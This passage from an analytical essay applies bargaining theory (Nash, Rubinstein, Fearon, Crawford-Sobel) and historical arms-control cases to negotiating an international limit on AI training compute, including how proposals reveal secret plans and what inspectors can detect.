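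The mathematician John Nash gave the standard answer to problems of this kind. As Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed, a few plausible conditions lead to one outcome, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If p1 and p2 are the logarithms of the leader's and the follower's ideal limits (27.48 and 26.70) and l is the logarithm of the agreed limit, that product is:

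(g1 − (p1 − l)) × (g2 − (l − p2))

Raising l adds to the leader's gain exactly what it takes from the follower's, so the two gains have a fixed sum. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives:

l = (p1 + p2 + g2 − g1) / 2

If both states value a deal equally, the limit is halfway between their preferred limits on a logarithmic scale, at about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If a deal is worth 0.6 to the leader and 1.0 to the follower, the limit rises to about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP.

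| Leader's g | Follower's g | Lowest limit the leader accepts | Highest limit the follower accepts | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 7.5 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 7.7 × 10^26 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 | none |

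The state that needs the deal less gets closer to the limit it prefers because it can credibly refuse more offers. In the second row, each state ends up 0.41 units better off than in a race. The leader could gain at most 0.6, so it gives up only 0.19, while the follower gives up 0.59. In the fourth row, the leader needs the deal so little that it gets its ideal limit. The formula would put the limit slightly higher, but neither state wants that.

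No limit is acceptable to both states if g1 + g2 is smaller than the gap between their ideals, which is 0.78 orders of magnitude here. In the last row the values add up to 0.7, so the leader's lowest acceptable limit is above the follower's highest, and better negotiators could not fix this.

Nash assumed that bargainers never settle for a deal if another would be better for both, that they gain equally if their positions are perfectly symmetrical, and that ruling out deals they would not have chosen anyway makes no difference. To prove that they choose the deal with the largest product of gains, he used units in which that deal gives each side a gain of 1, and showed that no available deal then gives the two sides more than 2 in total. He enclosed the available deals in a larger, symmetrical set with the same maximum total, where the first two assumptions make equal gains of 1 the only possible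 solution. By the third assumption, removing the extra deals does not change that choice.

Nash could choose the units freely because they have no effect on the outcome. If the leader cared twice as much about everything, including the race, the limit would stay the same. The limit depends only on how many orders of magnitude each state would give up for a deal.

The model also assumes that the bargainers are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences. Governments that keep their training plans secret are far from meeting these assumptions, so the formula is more useful for judging who has the stronger position than for forecasting the outcome. When Kissinger and Gromyko haggled over the start date of the 1974 test limit, they ended up a day from the midpoint of their opening positions, which fits the formula's prediction for equal values of g. But bargainers often split the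 difference simply because it looks fair.

### Offers, counteroffers and impatience

Nash described the outcome of bargaining but not the negotiation that leads to it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) added the negotiation. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, which is worth less to each of them with every round that passes. If a player's discount factor is 0.9, a deal in the next round is worth 90% as much to that player as the same deal now.

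Suppose that the leader makes the first offer and keeps a share x. The follower accepts if it gets at least as much as it could by waiting a round and making its own offer, which would give it a share y. The leader will therefore offer 1 − x = d2 × y, where d2 is the follower's discount factor. The same reasoning applies when the follower makes the offer, so 1 − y = d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives the leader's share:

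x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

With g1 = 0.6 and g2 = 1.0, the states have 0.82 units to divide, which is the total value of a deal minus the gap between their ideals. If both discount factors are 0.9 and the leader offers first, it gets 53% of those units and the limit is 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP. If the follower offers first, the limit is 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The advantage of offering first disappears as the rounds get shorter and the discount factors approach 1, and the result approaches the Nash solution.

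A difference in patience matters much more. If the leader moves first and has a factor of 0.9 while the follower has 0.8, the limit is 2.9 × 10^27, almost the leader's own plan. With the factors reversed, it is 1.5 × 10^27. Rubinstein also solved a version in which players lose a fixed amount each round instead of a percentage. The player who loses less per round gets the whole pie if it moves first, and nearly all of it if it moves second. Patience helps in both versions, but how much it helps depends heavily on whether delay takes away a percentage or a fixed amount.

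How patient a government is when negotiating a training limit depends largely on what happens to the two programmes during the talks. Each month of delay hurts a government that fears the race, but delay may help a government whose company is about to finish a large run, because it will have the model whatever the limit is.

The midpoint also rises as the plans grow. If both plans grow fivefold a year, it goes from 1.2 × 10^27 to 6.1 × 10^27 after one year of talks, although the ratio between the plans is unchanged. If the leader's plan grows fivefold and the follower's only threefold, the ratio rises from six to ten, and the gap from 0.78 to 1.0 orders of magnitude. Two states that each value a deal at 0.45 could agree today but not a year later, so a government that delays to get a better number may find that no number is acceptable to both.

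In Rubinstein's model the players understand all this and agree at once. Real talks rarely end so quickly, and hidden information is only one possible reason. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) have the players play another game against each other until they agree. If the players are patient enough, they may delay agreement even though both are fully rational and know everything about each other. AI talks would have this form, since both states would keep training models while they negotiated.

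### Why a lasting treaty is harder to agree

A treaty that both sides expect to last is easier to enforce, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states also have more reason to hold out for better terms when they expect to live with them for a long time.

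His model has two phases. Two states first bargain over which of two possible agreements to adopt, one better for each of them, and then have to enforce it. In the first phase each side waits for the other to concede, and both bear the cost of having no agreement. A state that waits longer has a better chance of the terms it prefers but pays more if the other side holds firm. If they don't settle immediately, the average delay is:

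(x − y) / (r × (1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)))

Here x − y is the difference between the two agreements, r is the yearly rate at which the states discount the future, and c1 and c2 are their yearly costs of going without a deal. Fearon gives an example with a difference of 1, costs of 5 each and a discount rate of 10%. The average delay is one year, and the states agree within the first year about 63% of the time. Halving the discount rate doubles the average delay to two years. If each state's cost is instead cut from 5 to 1, as if neither feared the race very much, the average delay rises to five years.

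The states wait even longer if they don't know each other's costs, because a state with low costs has to hold out for a long time to prove that they are low. In a second version of the model, each state has a cost between 1 and 2 that only it knows. At a discount rate of 10%, a state with a cost of 2 concedes at once, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for four years, and one with a cost of 1.2 holds out for eleven.

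These long delays come partly from allowing only two agreements, with no compromise between them. Fearon acknowledges this, and says that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when the states can offer anything in between. A training limit could be any number, which should make compromise easier. But negotiators may consider mainly powers of ten, which the published proposals often use, and that would leave them few options. With g1 = 0.6 and g2 = 1.0, 10^27 is the only power of ten that both states would accept. They might settle on it quickly for that reason, although it is only about half of the Nash solution and so favours the follower.

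Fearon argues that his theory helps explain the early Cold War arms competition, and he also draws on trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. The 1974 test limit also fits the pattern, because the two delegations left the number blank until a summit forced a decision.

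This suggests that the first treaty should be short-term. The states have less reason to fight over a limit that expires after two years than over a permanent one, especially when training runs grow so fast that a permanent limit would soon constrain everyone. But a short treaty is harder to enforce, because each state would value the treaty's future less and so have less to lose by cheating. The two governments would also soon have to bargain again.

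Fearon also notes that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they don't expect anyone to keep. If neither government believed that inspectors could detect a large secret training run, they might quickly agree to almost any number. A fast agreement could therefore be a sign that neither government expects the other to comply.

When states keep some kinds of secrets, there may be no way to organise the talks that guarantees agreement. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) studies two countries that either settle a dispute or go to war. If each is unsure only about how much harm a war would do to the other, some bargaining procedures always keep the peace. If each is unsure about the other's strength and war would do fairly little harm, every procedure with voluntary agreements leaves some chance of war. A secret training programme is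 closer to hidden strength, because it affects how both sides would fare in a race. If the analogy holds, a good procedure can make agreement more likely but can't guarantee it.

### Rules for turning two proposals into one limit

The states could agree in advance on a rule instead of haggling. The simplest rule is for each state to propose a limit and for the lower of the two to apply to both. Under this lowest-proposal rule, neither state in the example can gain by misstating its ideal limit. If the leader proposed more than 3 × 10^27, nothing would change, and if it proposed less than the follower, it would make its own result worse. The follower already gets the limit it wants.

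Averaging the two proposals would encourage both states to exaggerate, though it would seem fairer. If the follower honestly proposed 5 × 10^26, the leader could propose 1.8 × 10^28 to bring the logarithmic average to its own ideal of 3 × 10^27. The follower could then propose 1.4 × 10^25 to bring the average back to 5 × 10^26. The two proposals would keep moving further from what each state actually wants.

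With three or more parties, the median has the same protection against exaggeration as the lowest proposal. A state whose ideal is above the median can't raise it by asking for even more, and a state whose ideal is below can't lower it by asking for even less. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which rules have this property when each participant reports only its favourite option. He assumed single-peaked preferences, meaning that each participant has one best option and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Among rules that treat everyone alike and never pick an option that all would want to change, only those that take the median of the proposals and some numbers fixed in advance ensure that no participant can gain by misreporting.

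With two states, there is one such fixed number, and the limit is the middle value of that number and the two proposals. If the states choose 10^27, the limit in the example is 10^27. A very low fixed number gives the same result as the lowest-proposal rule, and a very high one makes the higher proposal the limit. The states therefore still have to bargain over the fixed number, which might be easier before either has a firm plan.

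A rule that encourages honest proposals may also produce a limit that one side rejects. The lowest-proposal rule gives 5 × 10^26, which leaves the leader 0.78 units worse off. A leader that values a deal at 0.6 units would reject that limit, and would probably refuse to use the rule at all. The median rule could be worse for the leader in a larger group. If three countries with plans around 10^26 joined the talks, the median would fall to about 10^26, which is below the follower's plan as well as the leader's.

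Moulin's result fails if a state's preference has two peaks, as the leader's does in the worked example with a=2, b=1.5 and r=1. That leader most dislikes a limit at the follower's plan. Suppose that it wants a deal badly enough to stay in the talks, that the follower proposes 5 × 10^26, and that the rules allow nothing below 10^26. If the leader proposes its own plan, which is its favourite limit, the lowest-proposal rule gives 5 × 10^26 and the leader loses 0.78. If it falsely proposes 10^26, it loses only 0.43. Its proposal would then look like restraint, though it would prefer a limit thirty times as high.

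### The least enthusiastic party

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed a "law of the least ambitious program". Under this law, if an agreement needs everyone's consent and the parties judge it only on its own merits, it can go no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) quotes the law and discusses when it applies.

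The leader is normally the party least enthusiastic about a training limit, because a lower limit restricts it more. The lowest-proposal rule therefore selects the most ambitious proposal, the opposite of what Underdal expected from negotiations that need unanimous consent. Under his law, the leader doesn't necessarily get its ideal limit. A leader with g = 0.6 would accept any limit down to 7.5 × 10^26, and the Nash solution is well above that.

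Hovi and Sprinz add that the advantage can shift from one party to the other after they sign. If an existing rule continues until everyone agrees to change it, the party that wanted it most can block its repeal. Under such a rule, a training limit of 10^28 might not restrict the leader in the first year but restrict it severely in the third, when the follower could veto an increase. A leader that foresaw this would ask for a higher limit at the start or for an expiry date.

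### The case for one common number

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that negotiating a single common commitment could reduce self-interest. In the climate talks, each country negotiated its own emissions quota and had a reason to ask for a generous one, as did the governments in the EU's trading system. In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, Weitzman (2014) recommended negotiating one minimum carbon price instead, with each country keeping its own revenue. A higher price would cost a country more, but it would also get every other country to cut emissions, which offsets the country's reason to argue for a low price.

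*Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested the idea with 500 people in a Munich laboratory. Participants played in groups of four, and each received some money to keep or invest in a common project. Every unit invested returned less than one unit to the investor but 2.2 units to the group, so each person did best by investing nothing and the group did best if everyone invested. In the main experiments, group members differed in wealth and in how much they benefited from the project.

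Before investing, members who chose to take part had three minutes to negotiate. In some groups, each person committed to an amount for themselves. Others tried to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each person. In a third set of groups, each member proposed a single minimum for all, and the lowest proposal applied. The experimenters enforced the commitments in some sessions and left people free to break them in others.

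| Design | Average investment, enforced | Average investment, not enforced | Share who joined the talks, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% | 83% |
| A separate amount for each person | 48% | 34% | 88% |
| One minimum for all | 83% | 52% | 82% |

Investments are given as percentages of the amount that would have been best for the group. The common minimum without enforcement did slightly better than either of the other designs with enforcement. Groups that tried to set separate amounts failed to agree in 57% of cases, mainly because they had to choose among many possible deals. When they did agree, they committed to 87% of that best amount. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four members identical, an equal split became the obvious choice, and groups setting separate amounts invested 58%, about the same as the 57% under the common minimum.

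A related experiment gives some support. *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration* studied groups in which the median proposal bound everyone, and median contributions were almost always above 80% of the maximum. In similar games without a binding rule, contributions average no more than 50%.

These results only partly carry over to two rival states. When the common minimum rises by one unit, each participant contributes one more unit and gets back their own rate of return multiplied by the number of participants. For the two members with a return of 0.4, that is 1.6 units in a group of four but only 0.8 in a pair. The theory behind the experiment therefore predicts that a pair including either of those members would not agree to any minimum above zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that the number of parties could change how well each design works.

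A training limit also differs from a common contribution because it affects only states that would otherwise exceed it, whereas everyone pays a minimum contribution or a carbon price. If the leader in the example agrees to go from 3 × 10^27 to 10^27, the follower does not have to cut anything, so the leader gets no matching sacrifice in return. Weitzman's argument begins to apply only when the limit is below 5 × 10^26, where both states have to cut. A leader might therefore prefer a treaty in which both states cut by the same percentage. They would still negotiate a single number, but they would first have to agree on the baselines from which to calculate the cuts.

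Agreement is easier on AI than on climate in one respect, because two countries already have nearly all of the most advanced AI computation. On climate, Schmidt and Ockenfels worry that some of the almost 200 countries will always want a weak agreement, so they suggest starting with a club of the main emitters. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, mention a common view that the joint American and Chinese announcement on emissions encouraged less willing countries. A training limit between the same two states could also encourage others.

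### Buying agreement with a second issue

Underdal's law assumes that the parties judge a proposal only on its own merits, so they can escape it by trading. In Nash's example of a trade, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, because each gives away a set of things that the other values more.

Two states could also use a concession to reach agreement when no single limit is acceptable to both. Suppose their ideal limits are 0.78 apart, and a deal is worth 0.3 to the leader and 0.4 to the follower. The deal's combined value is then 0.08 less than the gap. A concession would make agreement possible if the state receiving it gains at least 0.08 more than the other state loses.

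The leader might relax its export controls so the follower could get enough chips to double its planned run. With the first set of weights from the worked example, the leader would lose 0.15 units on the scale used here and the follower would gain 0.45. The Nash solution then exists, at 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. But the treaty would cut the leader's run by only 9%, while the follower's run doubled. To reach an agreement, the two states would have given up most of the restraint it was supposed to provide, though it might still prevent a race to much larger runs.

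A concession by the follower lowers the limit. Suppose the follower admits foreign inspectors to its data centres, losing 0.1 units from reduced secrecy, while a leader that fears hidden projects gains 0.4. The limit is then 7.7 × 10^26, about a quarter of the leader's plan. The inspection figures are invented, but in general the side that grants the extra concession gets a limit closer to its own ideal. A follower that accepted a later start date, like the one the American weapons laboratories obtained in 1974, could ask for a lower limit in return.

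Fey and Ramsay found that subsidies from a third country or an international organisation can make a peaceful settlement possible when two rivals could not guarantee one on their own. Countries without large training runs that share the danger from them could, for example, pay for inspections.

Every added issue also gives the states more to disagree about. The rules that reward honest proposals work only for picking a point on a single scale, so they can't be used to decide how many inspections a given number of chips is worth. Schmidt and Ockenfels's groups struggled to agree on four amounts of money in three minutes, and most of those that tried to tailor the amounts to each member reached no agreement. Two governments would have more time, but they would also be trading things that have no common unit. If both would accept some single limit, it may be safer to settle that first and trade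 only to close a remaining gap.

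## What a proposed limit reveals about secret plans

A government bargaining over a limit has to propose a number, and that number is evidence about its planned training runs. In the worked example, each state would ask for about 1.8 times its plan. If the follower knows this and the leader proposes 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, the follower can divide by 1.8 and conclude that the leader plans a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

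In practice, the follower would not know the multiple so exactly, because it depends on how unsure the leader is about its own needs. With the same penalties for error, the multiple ranges from 1.2 to 2.6, so the same proposal could come from a leader planning anything from 2.1 × 10^27 to 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The multiple also depends on motives. A follower that expects the leader to use all the compute the limit allows asks for only 0.74 times its own plan, and a leader that divided this by 1.8 would underestimate the plan by more than half. A state that fears its rival more than it values its own progress may ask for the lowest limit on offer whatever it plans, in which case its rival could infer little about its plan from the proposal.

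States reveal less about their plans if they round their proposals up to the next power of ten. The leader then proposes 10^28, and the follower can conclude only that the leader's plan is between about 5.6 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^27. The follower's proposal rises from 9 × 10^26 to 10^27, which implies a plan between 5.6 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^26. Each plan is now uncertain by a factor of ten, though the proposals still show which state is ahead. The drawback for the leader is that the limit it proposes is 3.3 times its plan, which gives an unexpectedly fast rival more room than the leader wanted.

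### Why only vague statements are believable

A government could also tell the other side what it plans, but if it wants a limit above its plan, it has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose that a mediator wants to set the limit at the leader's plan, while the leader wants 1.8 times its plan. The mediator thinks the plan could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, with every point on the logarithmic scale equally likely. If the mediator believed any figure it heard, a leader planning 3 × 10^27 would claim 5.4 × 10^27. The mediator would learn to divide by 1.8, the leader would multiply by 1.8 again, and soon the mediator could learn nothing from the figures.

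In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when making a statement carries no penalty and the two sides want different things, the speaker can credibly say only which of a few broad ranges the truth is in. In the example there are two ranges, divided at about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the leader says its plan is below that boundary, the mediator picks the middle of the lower range, 1.8 × 10^26. If the leader says its plan is above it, the mediator picks 1.8 × 10^27.

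Leaders no longer gain by lying, because the lie has to be so large. A leader planning 2 × 10^26 wants a limit of 3.6 × 10^26. If it tells the truth, it gets half the limit it wants. If it lies, it gets five times the limit it wants, which is further off on a logarithmic scale. But a leader planning 3 × 10^27 can't credibly say that it needs a limit above 1.8 × 10^27, because a leader with a smaller plan would say the same.

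*Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) summarises the result that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. If the leader wanted a limit only 1.2 times its plan, the mediator could distinguish up to four ranges in which the plan might fall. If the leader wanted a limit more than about 3.2 times its plan, nothing it said would be believable.

Trager studies threats of war, and he argues that states can convey more in talks on two issues than in talks on one. In his model, a state makes demands, its rival decides what to concede, and the state then decides whether to fight. If they disagree about only one issue, a state that doesn't care much about it makes the same threat as one that does, so the rival learns nothing from the threat.

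Trager gives a numerical example with two issues. A state values getting its way on both at 50 and war at 20. Losing an issue lowers the state's payoff by 35 if the issue is important to it and by 5 if not. Its rival thinks each issue has a 60% chance of being important to the state.

A state that cares about only one of the issues does best to say so. The rival then concedes that issue and keeps the other, which leaves the state with 50 − 5 = 45. If the state claimed to care about both, the rival would concede both 64% of the time. The other 36% of the time it would concede neither and there would be war, so the state would average 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2. By admitting that it would not fight over one issue, the state convinces its rival that it would certainly fight over the other. Some bluffing remains, because a state that cares about neither issue does slightly better by claiming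 to care about both.

In talks on a training treaty, the second issue could be the start date. If the leading state offers to accept a low limit in return for an 18-month delay, the limit is a real concession, so its rival has reason to believe that the delay matters. The offer also suggests that the leading state has a large training run to finish before the treaty takes effect. In 1974, the American insistence on a late start gave Soviet negotiators a similar hint about unfinished tests. Negotiating over several issues therefore makes a deal easier to reach, but it also makes it harder for states to keep their plans secret.

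### The Japanese cables of 1921

The best-documented leak of a negotiating position happened at the Washington conference, where the naval powers also set the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers. The main dispute was over battleships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American secretary of state, Hughes, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the powers stop building battleships and scrap many existing ones. The remaining American, British and Japanese fleets would be in the ratio 10:10:6, but Japan wanted its share to be 7.

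Hughes could read much of what the Japanese delegation and Tokyo wrote to each other because a codebreaking office in New York under Herbert Yardley, later known as the American Black Chamber, had broken Japan's diplomatic codes. The State and War Departments jointly funded the office. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, reconstructs the traffic and finds that the first translations had reached Washington by February 1920. According to the U.S. Army, the office deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages during the conference period.

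Cables from the summer of 1921 had already reassured Hughes that Japan and Britain, then allies, were not coordinating against him. On 20 October Tokyo told its delegation that Japan might reduce its fleet if it kept a "proper ratio" and the situation in the Pacific stayed much the same. The cables about the ratio itself came after Hughes's speech.

| Date in 1921 | Sender | Position on the ratio of American to Japanese battleships |
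|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Delegation | 10:7, with possible changes later |
| 19 November | Tokyo | three versions, from 10:7.5 to 10:7 |
| 28 November | Tokyo | 10:7; failing that, 10:6.5; failing that, 10:6 if Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers froze or reduced their Pacific fortifications; as a last resort, Hughes's original 10:6 |
| 10 December | Tokyo | 10:6, in return for a freeze on Pacific fortifications |

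In the cable of 28 November, Tokyo also told the delegates to avoid any "clash" with the United States and Britain. On 2 December the head of the Japanese delegation, Baron Kato, told Hughes that the demand for 10:7 came from Tokyo and that the government and parliament supported it. Markle argues that Hughes knew this was false, since the intercepts showed that the demand came from the delegation itself. Hughes held to 10:6. On 12 December he agreed to freeze fortifications in the Philippines and Guam but not in Hawaii, and three days later the three powers settled the ratio at 10:10:6, with Japan keeping the *Mutsu*.

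American histories often present this as a triumph of codebreaking. NSA's *Yardley and Yap* credits Yardley's office with showing that Japan would settle for less. It also describes a similar success over the Pacific island of Yap, where the United States wanted rights to a telegraph cable. Decrypts showed that Japan was eager to settle if the Americans respected its mandate over the island, and that its European supporters were losing interest. HistoryNet estimates that the drop from 7 to 6 deprived Japan of the equivalent of three battleships. That seems high, since the difference is 52,500 tons when calculated from the final American total of 525,000 tons, or one and a half new ships of the 35,000 tons that the powers discussed.

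The timing also makes it doubtful that the intercepts changed Hughes's position. On 27 November, the day before Tokyo sent its list of fallback positions, he wrote to Charles Warren, the American ambassador there, that he intended to stand by his original proposal. Decrypts took between one day and two weeks to reach him, so the list may have arrived as late as 12 December. Warren had already learned much the same by talking to Japanese officials. He reported on 17 November that the prime minister was satisfied with the ratio apart from "slight modifications", and six days later that there was no reason for large concessions to Kato.

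Kato himself revealed part of Japan's position. On 1 December he told the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that an agreement on fortifications would help to explain a 10:6 ratio to the Japanese public, and he let Balfour pass this on to Hughes. Markle concludes that the intercepts mainly confirmed what Hughes had decided before the conference.

Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, is also sceptical. He accepts that the intercepts helped the Americans get Japan to accept a lower ratio, but thinks the ratio "might have emerged anyway", because Britain and the United States both demanded it and had strong positions. The New York Times had guessed the lowest ratio that Japan would accept. Ferris adds that Japan did well out of the treaty, since it would have fallen much further behind in a building race and it scrapped fewer ships than Britain or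 the United States.

The terms support the sceptics. Japan got roughly its third position, not its last resort, so Hughes did not take everything the cables showed he could get. The intercepts may have been more useful in showing him which concession would be enough. He gave up little by offering the freeze, because leading senators had said Congress would not pay for new Pacific fortifications.

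The American position was much safer. Hughes had settled it at home and kept it secret, and because he was the host, nobody had to cable it. British codebreakers could read the main Japanese and American codes but could not intercept the traffic between Tokyo and Washington. The next successful conference met in London in 1930, and Britain appears to have read the messages of all the foreign delegations. American naval codebreakers had warned that the State Department's codes would be "hopelessly compromised" there and had offered a backup system, but the department did not adopt it.

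### A leaked reservation point and a leaked plan

The 1921 cables exposed Japan's reservation point. Its building plans were already fairly well known, because battleships took years to build in yards that foreigners could watch. In AI, the reservation point and the plan may both be secret, and leaking one has different effects from leaking the other.

In the example where a deal was worth 0.6 units to the leader and 1.0 to the follower, the Nash solution was about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, but the leader would have accepted 7.5 × 10^26. If only the follower knows that lower figure, it can insist on a limit just above that figure and get nearly all of the 0.82 units the two would otherwise have shared.

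A follower that learns only the leader's plan, 3 × 10^27, still has to guess the lowest limit the leader would accept. That reservation point could be 3.0 × 10^26 or 1.9 × 10^27, depending on how much the leader values a deal. The leaked plan is therefore less useful in the talks than the reservation point would be, but the follower can also use it outside them to order more chips, time its own run to finish first, or decide which data centre to spy on or sabotage. The plan stays useful until the run is over, particularly if the talks fail, whereas the reservation point loses its value once both sides sign.

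### What inspectors need to see

A signed limit reveals even more, because each side has to prove that it complies. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it learns to attack or start an arms race. If no level of inspection does both, the two states can't make a deal.

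They express the first condition as an inequality. If the periods are short enough to ignore discounting, it is:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance a secret programme succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is what the state would lose if the deal collapsed, up to the most the other side could offer for compliance. G is the advantage from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. Success ends the deal, as detection does, because Coe and Vaynman assume that success becomes obvious at once.

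With invented values of S = 2, G = 10, k = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the chance of detection has to be at least 33%. If a secret programme works twice as fast (λ = 0.2), the chance has to be at least 88%. If inspection good enough for a 60% chance of detection would also expose the state to attack, a deal would be possible with the slow programme but not the fast one.

Coe and Vaynman use the model to explain why the powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or aircraft. The powers could count each other's battleships without inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required visits to factories and depots, and Britain refused because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks were. In Iraq before 2003, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his security service. The CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so Hussein had reason to think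 the visits would help people who wanted to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors even though he no longer had the banned weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided the problem in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

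Security can also be a pretext for refusing inspection. Coe and Vaynman report that before the 1987 treaty, Soviet leaders decided that their military was resisting inspectors mostly to hide waste and incompetence. AI companies might likewise claim that revealing ordinary commercial secrets would endanger the nation.

An inspector can work out a training run's total FLOP from the chips and how long and hard they run, without seeing the training data, the model's design or its parameters. But if a state had to declare the place and date of a run in advance, a rival would learn where a valuable model will be and when it will be finished. States could reduce this risk by agreeing on the limit first and declaring runs afterwards, so that no state discloses a plan while its rival can still respond with a larger one. A monitoring device could also, like the missile sensor, report only whether a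 run was below the limit. If the limit is 10^28 FLOP, the device would give the same reading for a run of 3 × 10^27 as for one of 9 × 10^27.

### What outsiders can already see

A proposed limit can reveal only what a rival doesn't already know. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports Epoch AI's counts of advanced AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips worldwide, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

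The chips' locations are much less certain. Epoch had used permits, company documents and satellite images to find sites housing only 15% of them. It was looking only for large sites, so a government with an intelligence service could find more.

A data centre is recognisable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. At 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, the cooling plant is unusually large for the building. Below that size, Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder. They cite a test of an automated image classifier that found every site above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones, but the sample was small. The table combines their estimates with the FLOP that each site could deliver in ninety days at 40% utilisation, as in the Colossus 2 example.

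| H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | FLOP in 90 days | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 | 6.2 × 10^26 | difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 | 6.2 × 10^25 | unusually large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.2 × 10^24 | cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 | 6.2 × 10^23 | fits in a 12-metre container |

Electricity records are of limited help in finding a hidden data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that a state that deliberately hid a site might keep 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents undetected. The follower's plan in the worked example would need about 81,000 for ninety days, so it might be hidden. The leader would need about 490,000, which would be far harder to hide.

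Even a complete map of data centres would not reveal a state's training plans. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a site has, but they cannot easily tell whether the chips are training one large model, running experiments or serving customers. Several developers may also share a site, as at Colossus 2. Capacity roughly caps a plan, and a proposed limit can narrow the range by implying a minimum. If a rival knows that a state's developers can manage at most 2.3 × 10^27, and the state's rounded proposal of 10^28 implies a plan of at least 5.6 × 10^26, the plan lies within a roughly fourfold range.

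Officials also learn by talking. In July 2026, after the American and Chinese governments had agreed to new talks on AI safety, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials saw the talks as a source of information about China's progress. One of them, Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said that talking was how the United States got "visibility into where China is going". She asked how it could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chinese officials can read these remarks too. The risk that the other side will exploit what it learns, which Coe and Vaynman describe, gives both delegations a reason to say little.

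### Proposing a number without revealing the plan

A neutral drafter, such as a group of researchers or a third country, can propose the first limit without knowing anyone's plans. Governments then have to respond, and their responses reveal something about their plans. A state that rejects 10^27 and accepts 10^28 reveals about as much as one that rounds its own proposal to a power of ten. The drafter helps mainly because no government has to state an exact figure.

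A government can also reveal its plans when the limit is set by a formula. Suppose the treaty sets the limit at four times the largest published estimate of a training run. If that estimate is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, the limit is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and a government can defend it without mentioning its own projects. But if the government insists on a multiple of at least six, which raises the limit to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, its rival may guess that it is planning a run just below that size.

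A government can also propose a range. A range of 10^27 to 10^28 conceals the plan well, but the rival will treat the bottom of the range as acceptable and start from there. Proposing a range may therefore protect the plan but expose the reservation point.

Sealed bids can protect both sides better, because each state submits a limit in secret and the other side learns only the result. How much the result reveals about the bids depends on the rule for combining them. The table assumes both states bid their ideal limits, 3 × 10^27 for the leader and 5 × 10^26 for the follower.

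| Rule | Announced limit | What the leader learns about the follower's bid | What the follower learns about the leader's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest proposal | 5 × 10^26 | exactly 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 or more |
| Logarithmic average | 1.2 × 10^27 | exactly 5 × 10^26 | exactly 3 × 10^27 |
| Middle value of the two bids and 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 or less | 10^27 or more |

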